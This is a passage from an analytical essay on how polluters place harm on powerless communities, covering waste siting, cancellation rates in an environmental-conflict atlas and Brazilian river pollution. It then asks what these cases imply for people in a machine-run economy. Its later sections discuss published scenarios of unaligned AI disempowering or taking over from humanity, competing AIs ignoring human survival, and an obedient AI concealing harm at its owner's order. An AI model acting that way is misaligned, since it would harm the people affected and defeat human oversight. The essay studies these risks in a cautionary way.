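Companies may respond to residents' power before any dispute, by building where they expect little resistance. *Testing for environmental racism* (Hamilton, 1995) examined where American companies that handled hazardous waste planned to add capacity between 1987 and 1992. In the zip codes chosen for expansion, 25 per cent of residents on average were not white, compared with 18 per cent in areas without net expansion. Hamilton tested whether this difference came from prejudice, how much residents would pay for a cleaner environment, or how likely they were to organize against a plant. The likelihood of organizing best explained the companies' choices.

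He measured collective action by voter turnout, and found that companies were more likely to expand where fewer people voted. Turnout is a reasonable but imperfect stand-in. Boyce, Klemer and colleagues (1999) defend its use across US states on the assumption that less powerful people vote less and have fewer other means of influence, such as donations. But voters also tend to be richer and better educated, so turnout may partly measure access to lawyers. The gap between 25 and 18 per cent describes who lived near the expansions, not the size of turnout's effect.

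A company's choice of site can increase the total harm as well as shift it. Hamilton (1993) points out in *Politics and Social Costs* that the place with the least opposition may not be where a plant does the least damage. Suppose a plant would do $20 million of harm in one town and $30 million in another. If the company expects to bear half of the cost in the first town but only a tenth in the second, it faces $10 million in the first and $3 million in the second, so it will build in the second town, where the plant does more damage.

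Some officials have looked for such towns deliberately. *Environmental Justice* (Banzhaf, Ma and Timmins, 2019), a review of the economics of who lives near pollution, gives the example of the Cerrell report, which consultants wrote for California's waste management board in 1984. The report described the communities least likely to protest against a waste site as poor and Catholic, with residents who had not been to college and did not belong to voluntary associations.

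### Thousands of conflicts in one atlas

The Environmental Justice Atlas is an online database in which researchers and activists record disputes over particular projects, such as a dam or a mine, from published sources. A team in Barcelona checks the entries. Scheidel, Del Bene and colleagues (2020), in *Environmental conflicts and defenders*, analyzed all 2,743 conflicts that the atlas had published by March 2019, half of which had begun in 2008 or later. They compared how often a project was canceled under different strategies:

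| Conflicts | Projects canceled |
|---|---|
| All | 11% |
| Residents mobilized before the project began | 17% |
| Fewer than five forms of protest | 7% |
| Ten or more forms of protest | 16% |
| Lawsuits and formal objections to the environmental assessment | 15.5% |
| Early mobilization, ten or more forms of protest, lawsuits and formal objections | 26.7% |

Projects were cancelled roughly twice as often when protest began early as when it began once a project was under way. This agrees with the record at Convent and with the advantage Tucson's residents had over those of Memphis. Scheidel and colleagues add that groups have more chances to intervene while a project is still being planned.

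The last row of the table rests on only 101 conflicts, 27 of which ended in cancellation. Even if they were a random sample, the underlying cancellation rate could plausibly be from 18 to 35 per cent. None of the comparisons adjusts for how profitable or advanced the projects were. A weak project might have collapsed without any protest, and people may put more effort into a campaign they think they can win. Formal objections are usually possible only before construction, so their apparent benefit must overlap with the benefit of starting early.

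Lawsuits alone had no significant association with project cancellation. Yet among the 1,220 conflicts with legal action, 34 per cent included a success in court and 18 per cent a failure. Many successes were awards of money or recognition of land rights, which can leave a project running. The result fits La Oroya better than Taranto, and it means that a legal victory can't be assumed to have stopped pollution.

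Panguna looks very unusual among these conflicts. Residents used sabotage in 3 per cent of them and damaged property in 7 per cent, while petitions and street protests each appeared in more than half. Most of the violence was against opponents of the projects, who were killed in 13 per cent of all conflicts and in 19 per cent of those that involved Indigenous people. These figures show that protest can be dangerous even without sabotage, but they can't show whether sabotage works.

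### When Brazil moved its borders

The best evidence that decision-makers discount harm to outsiders comes from research on river pollution. Brazil split many of its counties in the 1980s and 1990s, and the number rose from 3,991 in 1980 to 5,507 in 2000. A new border can move people downstream out of a mayor's electorate without changing the river. Lipscomb and Mobarak (2017), in *Decentralization and Pollution Spillovers*, used these border changes to study how pollution changes when it harms people outside the county.

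The study used 5,989 quarterly observations from 372 pairs of upstream and downstream monitoring stations. It measured biochemical oxygen demand, the amount of oxygen that microbes use as they break down waste in the water, which rises with sewage. It compared each stretch of river with itself before and after a border moved, and allowed for population, income and existing trends, so the results can't be explained by borders simply running through dirtier places.

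Each additional county border between two stations raised pollution by about 3 per cent. Pollution also rose by 1.5 to 3 per cent for every kilometer closer to where a river left the county. Just past the border the pattern reversed, apparently because the next county kept its own upstream stretch cleaner. Satellite images showed slightly faster growth in lights near the downstream exit, which suggests that county governments were letting people settle there, often without sewers.

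These effects are small, but they add up when a river crosses many borders. Five extra crossings at 3 per cent each raise pollution by about 16 per cent by the last station. The estimate for crossings is also less secure than it first appears. When Lipscomb and Mobarak tested it by treating the borders as if they had moved earlier than they did, they still found an increase of about 2 per cent per crossing. This was not statistically significant, but it is too close to the real estimate to be very reassuring. The result for distance held up better under the same test, since pollution did not rise toward the imaginary borders.

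Two further checks support the explanation. Mud and other pollution from soil erosion, which a county can't easily shift toward its downstream border, did not show the same border pattern. The effect of borders was also weaker where neighboring counties found it easier to cooperate. American states seem to do the same. The estimates in Sigman's *Transboundary Spillovers and Decentralization of Environmental Policies* suggest that water quality is about 4 per cent worse because states that enforce the Clean Water Act themselves let pollution flow to their neighbors.

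Both studies measure ordinary local government, without a company town, a cover-up or an especially cruel official. Even there, w falls when the people harmed can't vote for the officials who make the decisions. Georgia's complaint against Tennessee's smelters rested on the same problem.

### Which came first, the plant or the poor?

Poor people and racial minorities in the United States live nearer to pollution on average, but this alone doesn't show that companies chose those neighborhoods. People with money can move away from smoke, and poorer people may move in because it makes housing cheaper. Economists call this "coming to the nuisance".

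The evidence supports both accounts to some degree. According to Banzhaf and colleagues, several studies find that plants went to areas where minorities were already overrepresented. One study that modeled companies' decisions attributes this mainly to cheap land, labor and transport. Studies of who moved in afterwards have conflicting results. The 2019 version of their review concludes that nobody yet knows how much each mechanism contributes.

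One difficulty is that the effects of migration may not show up in comparisons of average income. Suppose a town cleans up its air and attracts people from a richer town nearby. If the newcomers were the poorest people in their old town but are richer than their new neighbors, average income rises in both towns. A researcher who compares the two increases may find no difference, even though people moved because of the cleaner air.

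A family that moved in after the plant was built can hardly be said to have accepted the harm freely if it could afford nowhere else. A town may also lose leverage as it becomes more polluted, because the first people to leave are likely to be those with savings, education and contacts, who would otherwise have hired a lawyer or run a campaign.

A cleanup can fail to help the people it was meant for. Cleaner air makes a neighborhood more attractive, so rents rise. Homeowners gain because their houses are worth more, but tenants may have to pay higher rent or leave. Banzhaf and colleagues therefore favor helping residents directly, for example to buy a home, as well as improving the place.

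Suppose residents could veto a plant or sell their consent to it. If the smoke did $5 million of harm and saved the company $12 million, the two sides could agree on any payment between those figures, and both would be better off than without the plant. If the company held the right to pollute instead, it would run the same plant and pay nothing. In theory, then, the veto would affect who gets the money more than how much the plant pollutes.

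In practice, bargains often go wrong because someone else negotiates for the residents. In 1988 a company proposed a toxic waste incinerator near Kettleman City, a Californian town where 90 per cent of residents were Hispanic and 40 per cent spoke no English. Officials gave poor notice of the meetings, held them in places hard to reach and provided translators only reluctantly. The county gave its initial approval. It stood to receive $7 million a year to spend across 1,400 square miles, while most of the harm would have stayed in one town.

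Some evidence suggests that residents get better terms when they take part. Communities near landfills obtained higher fees from the operators when citizens joined the negotiations. Studies of law enforcement also find more inspections and penalties around plants where residents are better able to organize. Race has no consistent separate effect in those studies, and one found stricter cleanup targets in areas with more minority residents. These findings are a reason for caution about attributing every weak cleanup to discrimination, but they don't rule out discrimination in the choice of where to put the plants.

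### The disputes that left no history

People write histories of Minamata because the harm was terrible and lasted for years, but they rarely write about factories that fitted a filter after the first complaint. A collection of famous cases will therefore make residents look weaker, and companies more stubborn, than they usually are.

The atlas reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. A dispute has to be visible before anyone can record it, and Scheidel and colleagues call their data a convenience sample that is not statistically representative of the world. Central Asia, parts of Russia and Central Africa have few entries. *We are protectors, not protestors*, a later study that uses the atlas, notes that some entries need updating as court cases and investments change.

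Suppose companies propose 1,000 plants, each in a different place. In 300 places, residents object and the company quietly withdraws. In 100, the objection grows into a public conflict, and companies cancel 11 of the plants. In the other 600, nobody objects. An atlas of public conflicts would show a success rate of 11 per cent, although residents got their way in 311 of the 400 places where they objected. If people in the other 600 places wanted to object but were afraid to, the success rate falls to 311 out of 1,000. The atlas would still show 11 per cent, because it covers only the 100 public conflicts.

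Heatmap Pro's January 2026 tally of canceled data centers has the same limitation. Working out how often opponents win also requires knowing how many projects went ahead despite objections.

### Cleaner air in rich countries

Air pollution records are the largest body of evidence against a gloomy reading of the cases. American emissions of sulfur dioxide, the gas that killed the trees around Ducktown, have fallen by more than 90 per cent since 1970, while the economy has roughly quadrupled. Britain's emissions have fallen even further. The average blood lead level of young American children has fallen by more than 90 per cent since the late 1970s.

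Filters, cleaner fuels and the replacement of coal by natural gas caused much of the fall in sulfur dioxide, and national regulation forced or hastened many of these changes. Some dirty industry also moved to poorer countries, so part of the improvement in rich ones may have come from shifting the harm to people elsewhere. But this can't explain most of the fall in sulfur dioxide, because power stations were the largest American source and the United States still generates nearly all of its own electricity.

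Supporters of national rules had political advantages that the residents of a single town lack. Car exhaust and drifting power station smoke reached rich voters, lawmakers and their children, so politicians took more of the harm into account. Millions of customers shared the cost. A rule that covers a whole industry also makes it harder for a company to threaten to leave one town for another.

The general improvement also helped people living beside factories, though they remained more exposed than others. If pollution falls by nine-tenths everywhere, a district with 40 units and a neighbor with 20 will end up with 4 and 2. The first district is still twice as polluted, but the gap has shrunk from 20 units to 2. This kind of politics does less for people exposed to chemicals that come from only a few plants. The United States had regulated sulfur dioxide for decades before it set strict limits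 on chloroprene, which came from a single plant and mainly affected one parish.

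## Whether the precedent holds for humans in a machine-centered economy

Clean-air rules in rich countries worked partly because politicians and their children breathed the same smoke as other voters. Some AI researchers worry about a machine-centered economy, run mostly by and for machines, in which whoever decides on production might not need clean air. No such economy exists, so past sacrifice zones can only suggest how people might fare in one. They are a good guide to what happens to people whom a producer doesn't need, but less so to whether those people could get help, because in the past help came from other people.

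### Fragile bodies and lost bargaining power

Human bodies depend on a narrow range of air, water, food and temperature that machines do not need. *The strategy-stealing assumption*, by the AI researcher Paul Christiano (2019), treats this fragility as a possible handicap in competition with AI systems that don't share human goals. Suppose people, with AI systems that serve them, control 99 per cent of the world's resources, and unaligned AI controls 1 per cent. If people can copy any strategy that works for the unaligned AI, they should do as well with each unit of resources and keep about 99 per cent. Fragility is one reason the copying might fail, because an AI could run its factories without regard for the air, while people who did so would poison themselves.

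Critch and Krueger (2020) point out in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* that machines already work under the ocean, in space and on Mars, where people can survive only with the help of machines. They argue that most possible states of the Earth would kill everyone, so AI that transformed the planet and that nobody could stop would probably bring about one of these states unless people worked to prevent it.

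This reasoning treats the future Earth a little like a planet picked at random. Machines would start on a planet that suits people, in factories that people designed, so the early changes might be mild. Critch and Krueger accept that the danger depends on how much effort people put into safety, and they don't estimate how large the danger is.

They also describe how such an economy might arise. Idealistic people set up companies that run themselves, perhaps to make finance or supply chains more efficient. Later, such companies mine ore, drill for oil and cut timber. If together they could sustain and expand an economy without people, people would have nothing to offer them in trade and could no longer influence them. Their waste and their use of resources would be hazardous by default, because nobody would have been in charge of making the whole economy safe. The companies could still agree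 to protect the environment, but they would need a reason other than the value of what people produce. The copper smelters at Ducktown were hazardous in much the same way, since their owners had nothing to gain from killing trees.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that markets and governments serve people partly because they need people. About 60 per cent of American output pays for labor, and those wages let people buy what companies make. Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and citizens who mostly obey the law without being forced, which gave them reasons to build schools and extend political rights. If machines did the work, these reasons to serve people would weaken even if no law changed. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* that people have some influence because they could stop working, and that this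 threat may one day be empty.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. Under relative disempowerment, people may be richer than today but control a shrinking share of the economy. Under absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs because machines outbid them for land, energy and raw materials. If people's income rose fivefold while demand from machines pushed up the price of land tenfold, they could afford only half as much land as before, even if entertainment had become almost free.

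The pollution cases support this argument only in part. Chisso needed workers in Minamata and still poisoned the bay, and the factory's union took the company's side. At La Oroya, workers used a strike to loosen a pollution deadline. Being needed as workers seldom won people cleaner air directly, but it may have mattered more indirectly, because the courts and elections that did help residents belonged to states that depended on their citizens. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of informal notes on the paper, accepts a similar point about culture. Societies could not let their customs become too harmful while they needed productive people, and AI would remove that limit.

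### Machines that do what their owners want

Much research on AI safety aims at intent alignment, which Christiano described on the podcast AXRP (2021) as an AI trying to do what you want it to do. Success would remove the danger of machines that pursue goals nobody gave them, but it would not protect people from harm that the machines' owners are willing to cause. The roast heaps at Ducktown and the acetaldehyde line at Minamata worked as their owners wanted. An obedient AI managing Chisso's plant would have kept the result of the cat experiment secret when told to.

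Alignment would still be worth having. An AI adviser working for the fishing families might have found the 1952 document notifying the prefecture about Chisso's mercury. But people around the Aral Sea knew why the water was disappearing and still lacked the power to bring it back.

Kulveit and colleagues therefore say that aligning individual AI systems with their designers' intentions is not sufficient. Critch and Krueger leave open whether ordinary politics could address the remaining risks. They cite the Montreal Protocol as a hopeful example. Governments signed this treaty against ozone-damaging chemicals in 1987, 14 years after scientists discovered the danger. But they also cite the stock market's "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, which happened when competing firms' trading programs interacted in ways nobody had planned.

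The ozone treaty is encouraging, but it had unusual advantages. Ozone loss threatened people in every country, including the makers of the chemicals and their customers, and industry could develop substitutes. The response still took 14 years, no faster than in most of the pollution cases.

### What an illness costs when wages fall

In December 1991, Lawrence Summers, then chief economist of the World Bank, signed a memo that circulated widely after it leaked. The excerpt known as *The Lawrence Summers Memo* (1991) suggested that the bank encourage polluting industries to move to poor countries. It measured the cost of unhealthy pollution by the earnings people lose through illness and death, so by its measure the same amount of pollution costs least in the country with the lowest wages. The memo added that the first increments of pollution in a clean place probably cost very little, and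 that richer people care more about small risks to their health.

Summers signed the memo, but Lant Pritchett, a young economist on his staff, wrote it, according to Harvard Magazine's *Toxic Memo* (2001). Pritchett said that the passage was an ironic aside in a seven-page critique of a draft report, and that someone had removed the context before leaking it. Summers took responsibility for the memo and later called its basic sentiment "obviously all wrong". The memo is therefore weak evidence of what the bank intended, but its conclusion follows from a real method of valuing health.

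Suppose one million people earn $10,000 a year each, and pollution makes them ill enough to lose 5 per cent of it. The counted loss is

1,000,000 × $10,000 × 0.05 = $500 million

If filters cost $100 million a year, they are well worth buying. Now suppose competition from machines reduces earnings by 95 per cent, to $500 each. The same illness costs

1,000,000 × $500 × 0.05 = $25 million

People are just as ill, but the filters are no longer worth their cost. This happens once average earnings fall below $2,000. Even a decision-maker with a w of 1 would refuse to abate, because this way of counting has shrunk H in the inequality w × H > A.

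Income from capital, such as dividends, can reverse the result, but only if the benefit of clean air is measured by what people would pay for it rather than by the earnings they lose to illness. Suppose each person also receives $8,000 a year from shares. The dividends arrive whether or not the shareholder is ill, so lost earnings remain at $25 million. But if people would give up 5 per cent of their total income of $8,500 to avoid the illness, together they could offer $425 million, more than four times the cost of the filters. This works only if most of them own shares and can act together. If a thousand investors owned everything, they could filter the air in their own houses for far less than $100 million, and everyone else would have little money to offer.

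People can vote whether or not they earn anything, so if most of the million want filters and their government controls the plant, the government can require them even when nobody has a job. A court-enforced right has a similar effect, because an owner facing an injunction will spend the $100 million if the plant's output is worth more than that. Both votes and rights depend on officials who can make the owner comply. The people of La Oroya had a judgment from an international court, but Peru mostly ignored it.

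### Humanity has no neighbors

Many past victims had no more economic value to the polluter than people might have to machines. Chisso did not need the fishing families, and Soviet planners were willing to lose the Aral fishery. But people in this position can still win if someone powerful takes their side. Georgia's farmers contributed little to Tennessee's copper companies, yet their state won limits on the smoke. Residents of Taranto found judges in Milan willing to shut the furnaces.

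The precedent would be weakest if all of humanity were harmed, because there would be no human outsiders to call on. No neighboring state would be unharmed, no distant newspaper readers could shame the owners, and people couldn't all move away, as most residents of Diamond did. The problem would be less severe at first, because machine industry would presumably damage particular places while people elsewhere still had money, votes and courts. AI systems that serve people might also help, though probably only with their owners' permission.

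As long as people own the machines, they have a strong reason to keep the atmosphere breathable. They can't easily escape a change in the whole planet's air, whereas the directors of the Ducktown company could escape its smoke by living in London. The reason is weaker for local pollution and not enough if the owners are poor, like the workers who took over the smelter at La Oroya. It would disappear if AI systems came to own themselves in practice, which Kulveit and colleagues consider possible.

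### Reasons to expect less harm

People who control most of the economy can forbid pollution, so they don't have to pollute to keep up with a rival that does. Suppose unaligned machines begin with 1 per cent of the economy and grow by 20 per cent a year, while the human part grows by 18 per cent because it pays for clean air. The machines would need more than 270 years to catch up. If people took 17 years to act, about as long as in the slower pollution cases, the machines' share would rise to only about 1.3 per cent.

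The answer is very different if the machine part of the economy grows much faster than the human part. If the machine part doubled every year while the human part grew by 20 per cent, the machine part would catch up in about nine years. A majority's power to forbid harm is therefore reassuring only if the majority notices the danger and acts while it is still a majority.

Machines also depend on supplies that are easily disrupted. Chip factories need extremely pure water and very clean air, data centers need cooling, and both need electricity. Whoever ran a machine economy would have to prevent some kinds of damage to keep it running, and people might still be able to disrupt it, as men disrupted the Panguna mine by cutting down pylons. But a factory can clean the air and water it uses without cleaning anyone else's, and it needs neither crops nor oxygen. A machine economy could also protect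 itself against sabotage by building a second power line, which Panguna lacked.

Growth need not come at residents' expense. American sulfur dioxide emissions fell for decades while the economy grew. If output grew a hundredfold, $100 million of filters would be a hundredth of its current share of output. But a company that can afford to cut pollution won't necessarily pay to do it, as Doe Run's record shows. People and machines would also still compete for land and for the planet's limited capacity to absorb heat and waste.

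### What a month's delay is worth

Christiano thinks that even an AI that controlled the Earth would need few of its resources to spare people. He argued this in a comment on *But why would the AI kill us?*, an essay by the AI safety researcher Nate Soares. Soares had argued that a powerful AI indifferent to people would kill them to use the energy and materials around them and to prevent them from building a rival AI.

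Christiano guessed that killing everyone would give an AI only between a billionth and a trillionth more resources. He thought the waste from very rapid industrial growth was a more plausible danger than an AI that consumed the biosphere for fuel. Keeping the Earth livable would slow the AI's expansion by "more like a month than a year", so even a slight preference for human survival would be enough to outweigh the delay. He noted that human societies would willingly spend much more than a trillionth of their resources, or about $100 a year for all of humanity, on protecting nature or on people they hardly care about.

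In the inequality, A would be so small that a w barely above zero would lead to abatement. In the pollution cases too, harm usually ended once stopping it had become cheap for the decision-maker. But if w were exactly zero, there would be no abatement, however small A was. Soares thinks making an AI care about people even a little is almost as hard as solving the entire alignment problem. He adds that an AI slightly fond of something like people might replace them with a version it preferred.

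The month is a guess, not a modeled estimate, and Christiano does not find it very comforting. He put the chance that an AI takeover would involve billions of deaths at roughly 50 per cent, mainly because of competition. A month could decide a conflict between two AIs, though it would hardly matter to an AI without rivals.

Suppose two equally large groups of machines each double every month. If one pauses for a month to protect the air and the other does not, the one that paused ends up with a third of the total instead of half. If both pause, they stay equal and lose only a month of growth. Each does better in the conflict by not pausing, whatever its rival does, so even two groups with some concern for people might wreck the planet. To avoid this, they would need an agreement that each could check and enforce. Christiano considers this kind of conflict the most likely reason humanity would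 die after an AI takeover. Soares expects such conflicts to be short, because one AI would soon gain a decisive lead. The winner could then pause for a month without falling behind a rival, but would do so only if it cared enough about people.

Human companies already face a mild version of this problem, as xAI did in Memphis. A rule that covers a whole industry removes most of the disadvantage of waiting, because rivals have to wait too. Competing machines would need an equivalent that covers every country with a large machine industry.

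### Whether people would let it happen

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that scenarios of gradual disempowerment leave out organized resistance. He says that Kulveit and colleagues describe feedback that worsens each problem but none that restrains it, and that they treat the public as onlookers. He expects the spread of AI to create political movements for and against it, much as new machinery led English textile workers to break power looms in 1811 and 1812. He also expects AI to spread differently in the United States, the European Union and China because their governments regulate it in different ways.

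Jedlička uses the term "social singularity" for an upheaval that people bring about because they expect extremely powerful AI. Such an upheaval could redirect or stop the technology before machines ran the economy, so forecasting a machine-centered economy might help prevent one.

Jedlička's complaint about passivity is somewhat unfair, because Kulveit and colleagues discuss strikes, boycotts and regulation at some length and argue that AI would weaken them. But he is right that people seldom accept serious harm quietly. Farmers marched on Tokyo, patients confronted Chisso's president and steelworkers blocked roads in Taranto. He is also careful not to assume that resistance succeeds, noting that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived and that a failed revolt can strengthen those in power. He warns of survivorship bias too, since societies that escaped earlier technological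 dangers may just have been lucky.

Two other papers disagree about how much votes and ownership would protect people. *How to Count AIs* (2026), which discusses companies run by AI systems and owned by people, argues that people would still vote, regulate AI and redistribute the profits to those who lost their jobs. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes a future in which people keep their votes and formal authority while real power passes to automated processes. In that future, each time officials leave a decision to these processes, they lose some of the skill and standing they would need to challenge the processes later.

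In the pollution cases, formal authority helped residents more when it included the power to stop production. The judges in the Taranto case had that power, but Tucson's council did not. In a machine-centered economy, people's votes would protect them only if the officials they elected could still stop the machines.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) distinguishes delegating decisions from permanent disempowerment. People often hand over decisions while keeping ways to change the rules, and they are permanently disempowered only if they also lose every realistic means of regaining influence. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that humanity could keep control of what it cares about without directly controlling AI systems.

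Georgia likewise obtained limits on a smelter's sulfur emissions without running the furnaces. People could probably obtain such limits most easily while machines still need human workers and permits, just as residents found proposed plants easier to stop than existing ones.
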